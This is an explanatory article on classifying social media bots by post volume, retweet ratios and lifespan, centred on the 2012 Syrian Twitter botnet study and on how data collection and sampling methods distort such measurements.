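# Classifying social bots by behaviour: post volume, retweet ratios and lifespan

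## Social bots, botnets and the idea of sorting accounts by role

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or partly, to post, follow people and share what others write, as a human user would. Some social bots work alone, while others belong to a botnet, a set of social bots under common control. Most research on social bots tries to tell them from people, but a smaller body of work takes known or suspected bots and sorts them by role. A role is the part an account plays in its botnet, which researchers infer from how much the account posts, whose posts it shares and how long it stays active. The best-known scheme of this kind describes a botnet that posted about the Syrian civil war on Twitter in 2012.

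### Bots and botnets

The word "bot" has had several meanings. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, traced it from the background scripts of early personal computing, through programs that held conversations, to the security literature of the 2000s. In that literature, a bot was a computer taken over by malware, and a botnet was a network of such computers, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, that sent spam or flooded websites with traffic. Twitter, founded in 2006, encouraged developers to automate and had an open application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another. Researchers began to call the resulting accounts bots too, though security specialists often preferred "sybils".

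Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016) distinguished the two senses of "botnet" in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, their study of the Syrian accounts. A social botnet consists of accounts and needs no virus or hijacked computers. One person with a script and fifty registered accounts could run one.

Definitions of an individual bot still differ, mainly over whether it must imitate people or cause harm. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reserved the word "social" for accounts that closely imitate people, which excludes a crude spam account that sends the same link all day. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, preferred to define bots by automation alone, because they considered it an objective criterion and intent and imitation more a matter of judgement. But Ng and Carley (2025), in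 *What is a Social Media Bot?*, found automation in all eighteen academic definitions they listed from 2016 to 2024.

The phrase "wholly or partly" matters in the definition because many accounts combine human and automated control. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, uses the common term "cyborg" for an account run sometimes by a human and sometimes by software.

### One post, fifty retweets

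A retweet shares another account's post with the retweeter's own followers, with the original author's name attached. Amplification means sharing posts in this way to make them reach more people, or look more popular, than they otherwise would.

Suppose an account posts that the markets in a certain city have reopened, and fifty other accounts retweet it within ten minutes. Someone who searches for the city's name may reasonably assume that fifty people thought the post worth sharing, even if one operator controls all fifty-one accounts. Abokhodair and colleagues opened their paper with a similar invented case, in which a student looking for news of Syria finds a headline-like post with thousands of retweets and traces it to an account with an almost empty profile. They feared that such retweets would create a false sense of consensus.

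Researchers usually draw such activity as a retweet network. Each account is a point, and an arrow runs from each retweeting account to the account it retweeted. In the example, fifty arrows would end at A. Farzam, Moradi and colleagues (2023) built their networks this way in *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter*.

### Detection and role classification

To detect bots, researchers usually train a machine-learning program to classify accounts as human or automated based on their profiles, behaviour, connections and language, according to Cresci and colleagues. The program gives each account a label or score, which researchers can use to estimate how common bots are. Ng and Carley, for instance, ran a detector called BotHunter on about 200 million Twitter users in datasets from seven events, including elections, film releases and the coronavirus pandemic. On average, it classified about 20%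 of users as bots, with a peak of 43% in the data on the 2020 US election.

Figures like these show how many bots took part, but not what each one did. In the example above, a perfect detector would label all fifty-one accounts as bots, even though only the account that posted the original message wrote anything.

Abokhodair and colleagues wanted to know whether the 130 accounts they had found all played the same role. They noted that researchers had studied automatic detection extensively but had given little attention to the behaviour of social botnets. Five years later, this had only partly changed. *BOTTER* (Pastor-Galindo, Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez, 2021) reviewed fifteen studies that had analysed Twitter bots after identifying them. All fifteen compared bots with other users, and seven tracked behaviour over time, but each used its own terms and experiments, which made their findings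 hard to combine.

Comparing bots with humans also hides differences in role among the bots, because it treats them as one group. In the example, retweets make up 98% of the group's output, but none of the fifty-one accounts has that ratio. A never retweets, and the others only retweet.

Stieglitz and colleagues wanted the finer division because different classes of bot affect communication differently and may require different methods to find. For instance, a detector that examines writing style can analyse A's posts, but it has no original text to analyse in the accounts that only retweet.

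Knowing each account's role helps a platform decide which accounts to suspend. Suspending A deprives the other fifty of material, at least until the operator registers a replacement, while suspending the fifty leaves A able to write, but for a much smaller audience. Some accounts at the edge of a botnet may also belong to real people who saw a post and shared it, and suspending them would punish the audience. Gorwa and Guilbeault argued more generally that confusion about what bots are and how they work had muddled the policy debate after the 2016 US election, when legislators were pressing Facebook and Twitter to crack down on bots as if they were all the same.

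Classifying a bot by role does not show whether it is beneficial. Ng and Carley list three open tasks, "Detect", "Differentiate" and "Disrupt", and by "Differentiate" they mean judging whether a bot's posts and interactions do good or harm. Counting posts is not enough to make that judgement, because an earthquake-warning service and a propaganda outlet may both post original messages steadily and seldom retweet anyone.

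Errors in bot detection also affect role classification, which starts from a list of individual accounts and will assign a role to any human included by mistake. Farzam and colleagues tested Botometer, a widely used detector, on more than a thousand Farsi-language accounts that people had labelled by hand. Average scores followed the expected order, with automated accounts highest and genuine users lowest, but individual scores overlapped a great deal. They concluded that the scores could be used to compare groups but should not be used to label individual accounts.

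### Typologies and taxonomies

In a typology, researchers fix the categories in advance, from theory or experience, and then place cases in them. In a taxonomy, they measure the cases first and derive the categories from the measurements. *Classifications of Innovations Survey and Future Directions* (2017) also distinguishes the two by whether theory or data comes first, and describes taxonomies as using statistical methods to sort the data by similarity.

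Most schemes for classifying bots have been typologies. Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed 103 papers and sorted bots into six categories by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and imitation of human behaviour (high, or low to none). Fake grassroots campaigners fall under malicious intent and high imitation, and automated news feeds under benign intent and low imitation. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016) sorted Twitter bots by function into broadcast bots, which spread information to a general audience, consumption bots, which gather content or provide updates such as weather reports for personal use, and spam bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault separated three questions that earlier writers had conflated: how a bot is built, how it operates on a platform and what people use it for.

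These typologies help specify what sort of bot is being discussed, but they are of little help in telling apart the accounts within a botnet. The six-cell table has a single entry for social botnets in political conflicts, so A and its fifty repeaters would share it. Intent is also a problem, because an observer who sees only an account's posts has to guess at it.

Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), who derived a taxonomy of bots on the discussion site Reddit in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, raised another objection to typologies. Researchers must choose a typology's dimensions and number of categories beforehand, so although it organises existing knowledge well, it is less likely to reveal a kind of bot that nobody had thought of.

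This is a fair objection, but someone building a taxonomy must still choose what to measure and, usually, how many groups to accept. In practice, researchers often mix the two approaches. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), which classifies protocols rather than accounts, follows a standard method that allows working both from concepts to cases and from cases to concepts. The Syrian scheme mixes the approaches differently. Its makers plotted each account's weekly activity, looked at the curves and named the patterns they saw.

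### What to measure

The role schemes with which this subject is mainly concerned rest on three measurements.

The simplest measure is weekly volume, the number of posts an account makes in a week, including retweets. Two measures describe retweeting. The retweet share is the portion of an account's posts that are retweets, and the bot-directed share is the portion of those retweets that repeat other bots in the same botnet. The last measure is lifespan, the time from an account's first observed post to its last. Lifespan is different from age. An account registered in 2009 that posted only during a six-week period in 2012 has a lifespan of six weeks.

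In the example, A writes 300 original posts in a week. One of the repeaters posts 200 times that week, always retweeting A. A shopkeeper in the city makes 40 posts, of which 10 are retweets, including one of A's report about the markets. A and the repeater both have a high weekly volume, but A's retweet share is 0% and the repeater's is 100%. The bot-directed share of retweets is 10% for the shopkeeper and 100% for the repeater.

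No single figure would be enough. A busy newsroom's account looks much like A in both volume and retweet share, and differs only in who retweets it. But calculating the bot-directed share requires a list of the botnet's members.

### How researchers obtain posts

All of these figures are counts over whatever posts a researcher has managed to collect, and the method of collection can change them considerably.

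The most common method is keyword collection, in which the researcher gathers posts that match a list of words or hashtags over some period. Farzam and colleagues did this for eleven topics that trended on Farsi Twitter between June 2019 and January 2020, collecting tweets on each from its rise to its decline. A dispute over a driver for the ride-hailing company Snapp, who had refused to carry a passenger because she was not wearing a hijab, yielded 144,347 tweets, and Valentine's Day yielded 7,962. The method does not require a list of suspected accounts, so it can find a botnet nobody was looking for, as it did with the Syrian botnet.

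The best-known fault of keyword collection is that most researchers pick the keywords ad hoc and usually with some bias, as Alizadeh, Zare and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users*. A second fault, which may be more serious for studying roles, is that the collection contains only the part of an account's activity that matches the keywords. Someone who posts about football all week and mentions Syria twice will appear in a dataset about Syria as posting twice a week. If both posts are retweets, that person will also appear to do nothing but retweet.

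Collecting whole account timelines avoids this. The researcher takes a list of accounts and retrieves everything each one has posted, as Sun and colleagues did from an archive of Reddit. This is the best material for all three measurements, but the researcher must know which accounts to look for and must usually collect their posts before the accounts disappear. Farzam and colleagues could obtain detector scores only for accounts that were still active, and requests for the follower lists of deactivated accounts failed. Platforms are more likely to suspend inauthentic accounts than genuine ones, so the missing accounts tend to be the ones of most interest.

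Random samples are the remaining option. For years Twitter provided a free live stream of about 1% of all tweets. Alizadeh and colleagues, citing other researchers' reconstruction of the method, report that a tweet entered the sample if it reached Twitter's servers between the 657th and the 666th millisecond of a second. This window covered ten milliseconds of every thousand, or 1%, and software able to time its posts precisely could manipulate the sample by aiming for it.

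A 1% sample of posts suits questions about the platform as a whole. Alizadeh and colleagues compared four ways of sampling US users in September and October 2022 and found that the 1% stream represented the population best. The sample is poorly suited to studying individual accounts. An account that posts 1,000 times a week will have about ten posts in the sample, enough to at least estimate its volume. An account that posts ten times a week will be absent from the sample in roughly nine weeks out of ten, and its lifespan will seem far shorter than it was.

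A keyword collection on a busy topic could also be an incomplete sample without the researcher intending it. *Assessing the Bias in Communication Networks Sampled from Twitter* (2012) reports that, in the year of the Syrian botnet, Twitter's search API reached back one week and limited the number of requests, while the streaming API delivered at most about 1% of the platform's traffic. *When is it Biased?* (2014) tested the random stream on tweets containing the word "syria" from four hours of 30 August 2013 and found that it followed the complete record closely. The keyword stream was sometimes biased, and the paper proposed using the random stream to identify when.

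Researchers have since lost much of this access. Twitter, now X, ended free use of its API in February 2023, and *Social Media Data Toolkit* (2026) describes a "Post-API" era in which companies restrict or charge for data that researchers once collected freely. This makes behaviour in particular harder to study. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) notes that bots can now post AI-generated text that defeats older content-based detectors, while platforms are making it harder to obtain the account data that other methods need.

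Researchers' access to data varies by platform. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that Bluesky has an open API, whereas researchers must apply for access to TikTok's. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to public data, though the data supplied may be incomplete. To test this, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared everything two test accounts saw in their feeds during two election periods with what TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces returned for the same posts. X has been slower to comply. According to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), the EU fined the company €120 million in late 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies in July 2026. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências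 da UE de transparência* (2026) reported that the plan covers researchers' access to data and that X has six months to carry it out, which puts the deadline in January 2027.

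## The five roles found in a Syrian botnet in 2012

Automated accounts were posting about Syria on Twitter at least a year before the botnet behind the Syrian scheme came to light. In April 2011 the Syrian blogger Anas Qtiesh identified seven of them in Global Voices' *Spam Bots Flooding Twitter to Drown Info About #Syria Protests [Updated]* (2011). Each repeated a fixed set of tweets every two to five minutes under the hashtag #Syria. Some posted old football results or photographs of the country, which made news of the protests harder to find. Within about a day, Twitter hid the accounts from searches for the hashtag but left them running. A company whose customers ran two of the accounts replied that real people operated both.

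Verkamp and Gupta, in *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013), compared political spam on Twitter in five incidents from 2011 and 2012, one of them in Syria. They found the spam too varied to support many generalisations, but in every incident the spammers had registered their accounts in blocks with automatically generated usernames.

Qtiesh noticed his accounts because they repeated themselves. Abokhodair and colleagues found theirs through retweets, and by accident.

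### How the botnet came to light

In April 2012, researchers began collecting tweets that contained the name of Syria or of one of five Syrian cities (Damascus, Aleppo, Idlib, Hama and Homs) in English or Arabic. Over 18 months they gathered between 150,000 and 500,000 tweets a day, about half in each language. They wanted to study how people tweeted and retweeted around events in the war, such as the massacre at Houla on 25 May 2012. In the retweet networks for several of these events, they kept finding the same clusters of accounts that retweeted one another.

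From these clusters they picked 20 accounts that posted in high volume, and looked up the profile and activity of each. Twitter had suspended 17 of the 20, and all 17 had stopped tweeting at the same moment, around 6:30 a.m. UTC on 20 November 2012. Their last tweets were all retweets of a single account, an automated news feed that Abokhodair and colleagues call @GB1. (They replaced all the account names with pseudonyms.)

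They then used snowball sampling, in which each case leads to the next. Starting from @GB1 and the 17 suspended accounts, they followed retweet links backwards in time until they had 130 usernames, which they named the Syrian social botnet. Because accounts joined the list through retweet links to accounts already on it, the later finding that members retweeted one another is partly circular.

### Three weekly counts

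Abokhodair and colleagues counted how many tweets each account posted per week, how many of those were retweets, and how many were retweets of other accounts in the botnet. The counts cover only tweets that matched the search terms. The graphs they used to sort the accounts span 35 weeks.

They also calculated two ratios. One is the bot-directed share, which had a median of 0.99 among core bots. The other divides an account's retweets of the botnet by all its tweets, and its median among core bots was 0.47. This second ratio differs from the retweet share, which counts retweets of anyone. For core bots the two are almost equal, because core bots retweeted hardly anyone outside the botnet:

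retweet share ≈ 0.4691 ÷ 0.9909 ≈ 0.47

A typical core bot posted 1,641 tweets in a week. Dividing one median by another suggests that roughly 770 of these were retweets of the botnet, 7 were retweets of outsiders, and the remaining 860 were not retweets. More than half of its tweets were therefore "original" in this sense, although software may have copied their text from a website.

### The roles

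The table gives the figures that Abokhodair and colleagues published for each role. The total of 115 core bots is 130 minus the 15 peripheral bots, and the number of core bots without a subtype is 115 minus the bots in the three subtypes.

| Role | Accounts | Median weekly volume | Retweets of the botnet ÷ all tweets (median) | Bot-directed share (median) | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core bots, all | 115 | 1,641 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1 to 32 weeks, median 10 |
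| Core: short-lived | 43 | not given | not given | not given | under 6 weeks, median 2 |
| Core: long-lived | 23 | not given | not given | not given | over 25 weeks, median 28 |
| Core: generator | 1 | 2,384.5 | 0 | not given | from week 14 to week 33 |
| Core: no subtype | 48 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Peripheral bots | 15 | 11 | not given | 0 | not given |

A rate of 1,641 tweets a week is about one every six minutes, day and night. The generator, @GB1, posted about once every four minutes and rarely retweeted anyone, while the other core bots retweeted it heavily.

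Peripheral bots normally posted no more than 70 tweets a week. Abokhodair and colleagues assumed that these accounts belonged to ordinary users who had retweeted the botnet without knowing what it was, but called them bots because they could not verify that a real person was behind each one. The term is misleading, since the researchers separated these accounts from the rest mainly because they probably were not bots.

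### From two core bots to sixty-four

Only two core bots were active in week 1. Week 1 fell in early April 2012, counting back from the suspension in week 33. The collection began around then, so the botnet may be older than its first observed week.

The botnet's activity was irregular for the first 13 weeks. All 43 short-lived bots appeared and disappeared within the first 11 weeks, and Abokhodair and colleagues thought the operators were probably trying out prototypes. @GB1 started in week 14, around the beginning of July. From then on the pattern settled, and the median volume rose to 3,449 tweets a week. The researchers suspected @GB1 was pivotal in making the botnet systematic.

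The timing fits this idea, but @GB1 was never the botnet's only source of material. The short-lived bots had gone before @GB1 started, so their retweet links must have been to other accounts. Later, some of the botnet's most successful tweets also came from other accounts. In week 28, a tweet by @CB7 received 730 retweets, all from the botnet, and ranked twelfth among the most retweeted tweets in the whole collection. A tweet by @LL1 came fourth the following week, with 1,041 retweets from the botnet. The botnet had only 130 accounts, so each must have retweeted that tweet about eight times on average.

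Each of @GB1's tweets ended in a hashtag of three random letters, such as #wqz. Abokhodair and colleagues guessed that these were identification codes but could not say what they were for. The hashtags may also have been added to make each tweet slightly different, since the Twitter rules that Global Voices had quoted in 2011 treated duplicate posts as a sign of spam.

In week 20, in the second half of August, all the core bots, including @GB1, stopped tweeting and later resumed, while the peripheral bots carried on. This pause is perhaps the best evidence in the study that one operator controlled the core bots. A fault in the data collection would have made the peripheral bots appear silent too, and dozens of unconnected people would be very unlikely to stop and restart together. The evidence also does not depend on who retweeted whom. It can't show whether the same operator controlled the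 43 short-lived bots, because they had disappeared by then.

The botnet peaked in week 28, in mid-October, when 64 core bots were active and posted a median of 5,733 tweets each, or one every 1.8 minutes. Multiplying the two figures gives about 367,000 tweets for the week, though this is only a rough estimate because the median may differ from the mean. The whole collection took in between about 1 million and 3.5 million tweets a week, so the botnet may have produced between a tenth and a third of all tweets posted under the search terms.

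Twitter shut the botnet down five weeks later. Abokhodair and colleagues did not know when Twitter had first detected it, and suggested it might have survived so long because it tweeted in Arabic. They gave its active life as 35 weeks, which does not fit a shutdown in week 33 or a maximum core-bot lifespan of 32 weeks. Since they tracked the botnet from April to December, 35 weeks is more likely the length of their observation period.

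Abokhodair and colleagues read about 1,000 of the botnet's tweets, excluding retweets, and compared them with similar samples of other Arabic and English tweets about Syria. News made up 53% of the botnet's tweets, against 35% of the Arabic sample and 38% of the English one, and many of its news tweets linked to three websites connected with the Syrian state news agency. Opinion made up only 12% of the botnet's tweets, against 45% of the Arabic sample and 26% of the English one. Nearly a third of the botnet's tweets had no clear connection to the war, compared with 3% to 4% in the other samples. Some of these covered harmless domestic matters such as a youth employment programme, which the researchers called smoke screening, and others covered foreign events such as Hurricane Sandy, which they called misdirection. To measure influence, the researchers listed the 100 most retweeted tweets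 of each week. The botnet had none on the list during roughly the first third of its life, but it eventually placed 181 there, about 5% of the available places. Accounts that probably belonged to real people had retweeted only 15 of the 181. The botnet therefore reached the list mostly by retweeting itself, which shows that it could distort a ranking but not that it persuaded many people. The researchers sampled the botnet as a whole, so their results do not show whether accounts in different roles posted about different things.

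### Two roles and three subtypes

Abokhodair and colleagues write that they placed each account in one of five categories, but short-lived, long-lived and generator bots are all subtypes of core bot. This leaves only two top-level roles, core and peripheral.

The subtypes are also based on different measurements, lifespan for two of them and a low retweet rate for the generator, so an account could belong to two subtypes at once. If @GB1 had started in week 1 and behaved the same way, it would have been both a generator and a long-lived bot.

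@GB1 fits awkwardly among the core bots, which typically devoted about half their activity to retweeting one another, because it did almost none of this. Abokhodair and colleagues counted it as a core bot because of its high volume and because it fell silent with the others in week 20 and after the shutdown. That seems sensible, but it means that a core bot need not direct a high share of its activity at other bots. @GB1 is also the only example of a generator, which is not enough to establish how much generators vary or whether a botnet usually has one.

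The 48 core bots without a subtype are a larger problem. They were the biggest group in the botnet and made up most of its core bots at its peak. Of the 64 core bots active in week 28, at most 23 were long-lived and one was the generator. The short-lived bots had all gone by week 11, so at least 40 of the 64 had no subtype. Abokhodair and colleagues label one of their graphs a "typical core bot", but they give no separate figures for this group.

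### Sorting by eye

Abokhodair and colleagues did not publish cut-offs between the core and peripheral roles. Some of their figures look like cut-offs but cannot be used that way. For example, they write that core bots normally posted more than 1,600 tweets a week, but the median was 1,641, so nearly half of the values behind it could have been below 1,600. Someone applying the scheme would not know where to put a new account that posts 500 times a week and has a bot-directed share of 40%. Later researchers who wanted to sort accounts consistently needed explicit rules.

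The researchers did not report whether a second person, given the same graphs, would have sorted the accounts in the same way. The one agreement test they published was for tweet topics. Two coders independently assigned topics to 120 English tweets and agreed at 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is a respectable result for classifying tweets by topic, but it doesn't show whether the roles were assigned reliably, and the botnet did not tweet in English.

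This matters more for some roles than for others. The median volumes of core and peripheral bots differ by a factor of about 150, and their median bot-directed shares are at opposite ends of the scale. The pause in week 20 also separates the two groups. A second person would probably have divided them in much the same way, unless many accounts fell in between, which the medians cannot show.

The lifespan subtypes have numerical limits that anyone with the data could apply. But a short-lived bot had to last under 6 weeks and do so within the first 11 weeks, so a core bot that appeared in week 22 and vanished three weeks later would not count. This restriction makes the contrast between brief early experiments and later stability look sharper than it may have been.

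It is also unclear whether the medians were taken over one average per account or over every week of every account, which would give long-lived bots much more weight. The median of exactly 0 for peripheral bots hints at weekly values. Abokhodair and colleagues assumed that each of these accounts had retweeted the botnet at least once. If so, each account's bot-directed share over its whole lifespan was above zero, and the median could be 0 only if they used weekly values or rounded down.

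### The 28-week lifespan

Abokhodair and colleagues write that the median lifespan rose to 28 weeks after week 14. This cannot be the median for accounts that started after week 14, because even an account that started in week 14 and ran until the shutdown in week 33 would have lasted 20 weeks at most.

The median of 28 weeks also cannot cover every account active after week 14, regardless of when it started. At least 64 core bots were active after week 14, since that many were active in week 28 alone, but only 23 core bots in the entire botnet lasted more than 25 weeks. That is fewer than half, so the median must be lower than 28. Even if all 15 peripheral bots had been active throughout, only 38 of 79 accounts would have lasted more than 25 weeks, which is still fewer than half.

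The figure most likely describes the 23 long-lived bots, whose median lifespan was also 28 weeks. It might instead describe the accounts active in week 14, if nearly all of them were long-lived bots.

In both cases the figure describes accounts from the botnet's early period. To last more than 25 weeks before the shutdown, a core bot had to start by about week 8, well before @GB1. The 28 weeks are therefore not evidence that the operators learned to make more durable accounts once the generator was running. Accounts that started later may have been just as durable, but Twitter suspended them sooner after they started. The rise in volume after week 14 does not have this problem, so it better supports the idea of a second stage.

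### Who belonged to the botnet

The list of 130 accounts may leave out many that fit the description of a peripheral bot, a probably genuine user who retweets core bots. Abokhodair and colleagues report that 237 human accounts and 1,043 bot accounts retweeted one of the botnet's opinion tweets, about a political cartoon. The second number must refer to retweets, since the botnet had only 130 members, and the first may too. But unless a handful of people made all 237 retweets, many more than 15 outsiders shared the botnet's material, and all of them would fit the description. Abokhodair and colleagues do not explain why they included 15 such accounts and left out the others. They do note that a broad search for a botnet's members will include real users, and the number of peripheral bots seems to depend largely on how broad the search is.

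The evidence for the core bots is stronger. Few people could tweet every 1.8 minutes around the clock for a week, and the accounts' shared silence in week 20 suggests common control. But the study has no direct evidence of who ran them, such as an operator's confession or records from Twitter. It also doesn't report when the accounts were registered, which would have allowed a comparison with the blocks of registrations that Verkamp and Gupta found.

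Other researchers could not easily check the list. Abokhodair and colleagues used pseudonyms to make the accounts harder to search for and to protect confidentiality. This was a reasonable precaution, since some may have belonged to real people tweeting about a civil war. They presented the work in Vancouver in 2015, according to DemTech's *Project Presentation at CSCW ’15* (2015), more than two years after the suspension.

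*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) recommends ignoring any claim about the prevalence or influence of social bots that comes without a list of account IDs. That would rule out the Syrian study's findings on influence, which seems too strict. The paper's main complaint is that researchers had relied on the scores of one detector, Botometer, and so had mistaken ordinary people for bots. Abokhodair and colleagues did not use Botometer, and they had a different kind of evidence for coordination. The paper also says that nobody had yet produced a credible example of a malicious bot posing as a human. The Syrian botnet is a weak counterexample, because Abokhodair and colleagues concluded that it made little attempt to seem human. The complaint about missing IDs does apply to their study, and it is most serious for the 43 short-lived bots, because the published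 evidence on them is little more than retweet links.

### How later writers changed the roles

Later work has kept the names of the roles more faithfully than their definitions. Agarwal, Al-khateeb and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the Use of Botnets and Their Evolution in Propaganda Dissemination*, make the original scheme clearer by listing three subtypes under core bots and keeping peripheral bots separate. But they describe short-lived and long-lived bots as accounts that seldom tweet and often retweet. The original study, by Abokhodair and colleagues, gives no separate figures for either subtype, and its core bots as a whole posted slightly more original tweets than retweets. Agarwal and colleagues also write that short-lived bots last under six weeks before Twitter suspends them. Abokhodair and colleagues do not say why these bots disappeared, and if the bots were prototypes, their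 operators may have abandoned them.

In *Social Bots and Their Coordination During Online Campaigns* (2021), Khaund, Kirdemir and colleagues dropped the subtypes and redefined the two main roles by position in the network. Their core bots are strongly connected accounts that generate content, and their peripheral bots are accounts lured into retweeting it. In the Syrian botnet, however, the core bots did most of the retweeting, and the peripheral bots had a median bot-directed share of 0. @GB1, which Abokhodair and colleagues treated as an exception among the core bots, fits Khaund and colleagues' definition of a core bot better than most of the other 114 do.

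## Weekly post counts

Weekly volume is the clearest difference between the two groups in the Syrian scheme, with a median of 1,641 posts for core bots and 11 for peripheral bots. But an account's typical week can be computed in several ways, and the same account can fall at either end of that range depending on the method.

### One account, several answers

An account might register on a Monday, post 3,000 times at a steady pace over the next two weeks, and then post nothing for a year.

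| Calculation | Posts per week | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median of the two active weeks | 1,500 | 214 |
| Mean of all 54 weeks | 56 | 8 |
| Median of all 54 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Lifetime average (total posts divided by account age) | 56 | 8 |
| Lifetime average, had the account registered three years before its first post | 14 | 2 |

The account resembles a Syrian core bot at 1,500 posts a week, but at 56 or 14 it falls in the range of the peripheral bots, which normally posted no more than 70 times a week. The first row describes the account while it was running, whereas the others depend heavily on how long it sat idle, so active weeks are usually the better basis for assigning a role.

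Counting only active weeks can also mislead, because a single post makes a week active. If the account also posted once in each of three other weeks, its active weeks would contain 1,500, 1,500, 1, 1 and 1 posts. The mean would be about 601 and the median 1. Researchers often prefer the median because one unusually busy week has little effect on it, but here it doesn't reflect the campaign at all. The day on which a week begins can also affect the result. If the account had started on a Thursday, its two weeks of posting would have touched three calendar weeks, with 857, 1,500 and 643 posts, and the median would have been 857.

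The lifetime average is popular because it needs only the total number of posts and the registration date from an account's profile. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) used it for people who wrote, retweeted or liked Twitter polls about the US presidential election, and called anyone who averaged more than 20 tweets a day "hyperactive". The invented account would have counted as hyperactive for its first 150 days and normal after that, although it posted nothing after day 14.

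### Posts that never reach the count

A keyword collection leaves out an account's posts on other subjects, which can make a busy account look quiet. It may also miss posts that do match. Twitter's keyword stream withheld some matching tweets when they arrived faster than a set limit, which was 50 a second in March 2020.

In *Variation across Scales*, Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020) measured the loss. They split 25 keywords related to cyberbullying among eight collecting programs, so that each would stay under the limit, and compared their combined collection with that of a single program. Over two weeks in October 2019, the eight programs collected about 114 million tweets, while the single program collected 60 million (53%) and missed 26% of the users entirely.

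If a sample keeps each post with probability p, the chance that an account with n posts disappears from it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With this formula, Wu and colleagues could estimate the number of missing users to within half a percent. At a sampling rate of 53%, a user who posts once has a 47% chance of being missing from the sample, while a user who posts ten times has about a 1 in 1,800 chance.

A 1% sample is much less reliable for low-volume accounts and usually misses them altogether. If an account with 11 posts does appear, multiplying its sampled posts by 100 to correct for the sampling gives an estimate of at least 100. *Aggregate Characterization of User Behavior in Twitter* (2014) reports that even a 10% sample omits most users with fewer than ten tweets.

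Sampling also affects which accounts researchers study. If they draw tweets at random and look up the accounts that posted them, an account's chance of selection is proportional to its post volume. A typical Syrian core bot would be about 150 times as likely to be drawn as a typical peripheral bot. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) used tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections to compare this method with drawing accounts directly, and found that the accounts drawn through their tweets were hyperactive.

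These calculations assume that every post has the same chance of selection, which is only roughly true. In the cyberbullying data, the single program received 78% of tweets in the best hour of the day and 41% in the worst. One account rose from 50th to 15th among the busiest users, mostly because it tended to post during a part of each second that Twitter sampled heavily.

Weekly post counts can be too low when the data is collected late, because some posts have since been deleted. For *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) tried in October 2021 to retrieve 3.48 million random tweets that the Internet Archive had saved as people posted them in 2020. Only 61% were still available. For tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory, only 15% were, probably because Twitter had announced the suspension of 70,000 accounts that promoted it. A late collection misses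 suspended accounts entirely and undercounts accounts that have deleted some of their own posts. Elmas notes that political trolls often delete all their tweets and reuse the account under a new identity.

### The Syrian peripheral accounts

Of these problems, keyword collection is the most likely to have affected the Syrian peripheral accounts. Every botnet tweet that Abokhodair and colleagues quote contains #Syria, even one about a BBC scandal, so the search terms probably caught nearly everything the core bots posted. A real person in Damascus would be unlikely to add #Syria to a tweet about everyday life, so the peripheral accounts' median of 11 may be a small part of what they posted. The 150-fold gap between the roles partly reflects how consistently the core bots used the hashtag.

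The median of 11 could also be too high if the researchers left out weeks in which an account posted nothing about Syria.

Sampling is harder to judge because Abokhodair and colleagues do not report whether Twitter withheld any tweets. *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication* (Tavares and Faisal, 2013) puts Twitter's traffic at 65 million tweets a day, so the stream's cap of about 1% of traffic would have been roughly 650,000. The Syrian collection took in at most 500,000 a day, so the cap may have applied only during sudden bursts. Any random losses would have reduced the counts for core and peripheral bots by about the same proportion, though they could have left a peripheral account with no recorded tweets in some weeks.

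Deletion probably mattered least, because the researchers tracked the botnet while it was running and still had the tweets of accounts that Twitter later suspended.

### Fifty posts a day

The best-known volume threshold in bot research, 50 posts a day, comes from Howard and Kollanyi's *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (2016), a short study of Twitter before the UK's EU referendum. They collected more than 1.5 million tweets from 313,832 accounts between 5 and 12 June 2016, using pro-Leave, pro-Remain and neutral hashtags. They defined "heavy automation" as posting at least 50 times a day, or 350 times during the collection. Accounts that met this threshold produced 14% of the tweets they classified by hashtag. Accounts that described themselves as bots, or used a known bot-launching platform, produced about 0.1%.

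Howard and Kollanyi did not test the threshold of 50 against accounts already known to be human or automated. They conceded that extremely heavy human users might reach it, especially if they mostly retweeted, and that a dormant bot might fall below it. Their category also included people who used scheduling software, so it was broader than bots. They judged seven of the ten busiest accounts to be almost certainly bots. Fewer than 2,000 accounts posted 100 times or more in the week and produced 32% of the traffic, but the researchers wrote that most of these were not bots.

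*Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) applies the same rule. To meet it, an account had to post 50 times a day with an election hashtag, or 450 times between 1 and 9 November. About one in 900 accounts did so (4,160 of 3.7 million), but they produced nearly 18% of the 18.9 million tweets. The 20 busiest accounts averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, while the average account posted once every two days. The paper also repeats the earlier concessions about heavy human users and dormant bots.

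Highly automated accounts had produced 27% of traffic around the third presidential debate in October. Kollanyi and colleagues said the share fell to 18% partly because accounts were disabled after the vote and partly because the collection period was nine days instead of four. Someone who posts 200 times during four days of debate and then stops would meet the threshold over four days but not the threshold of 450 over nine. Their counts for Election Day were also incomplete because the collection hit Twitter's cap of 170,000 tweets an hour. Some accounts may have fallen short of 450 only because Twitter withheld their tweets.

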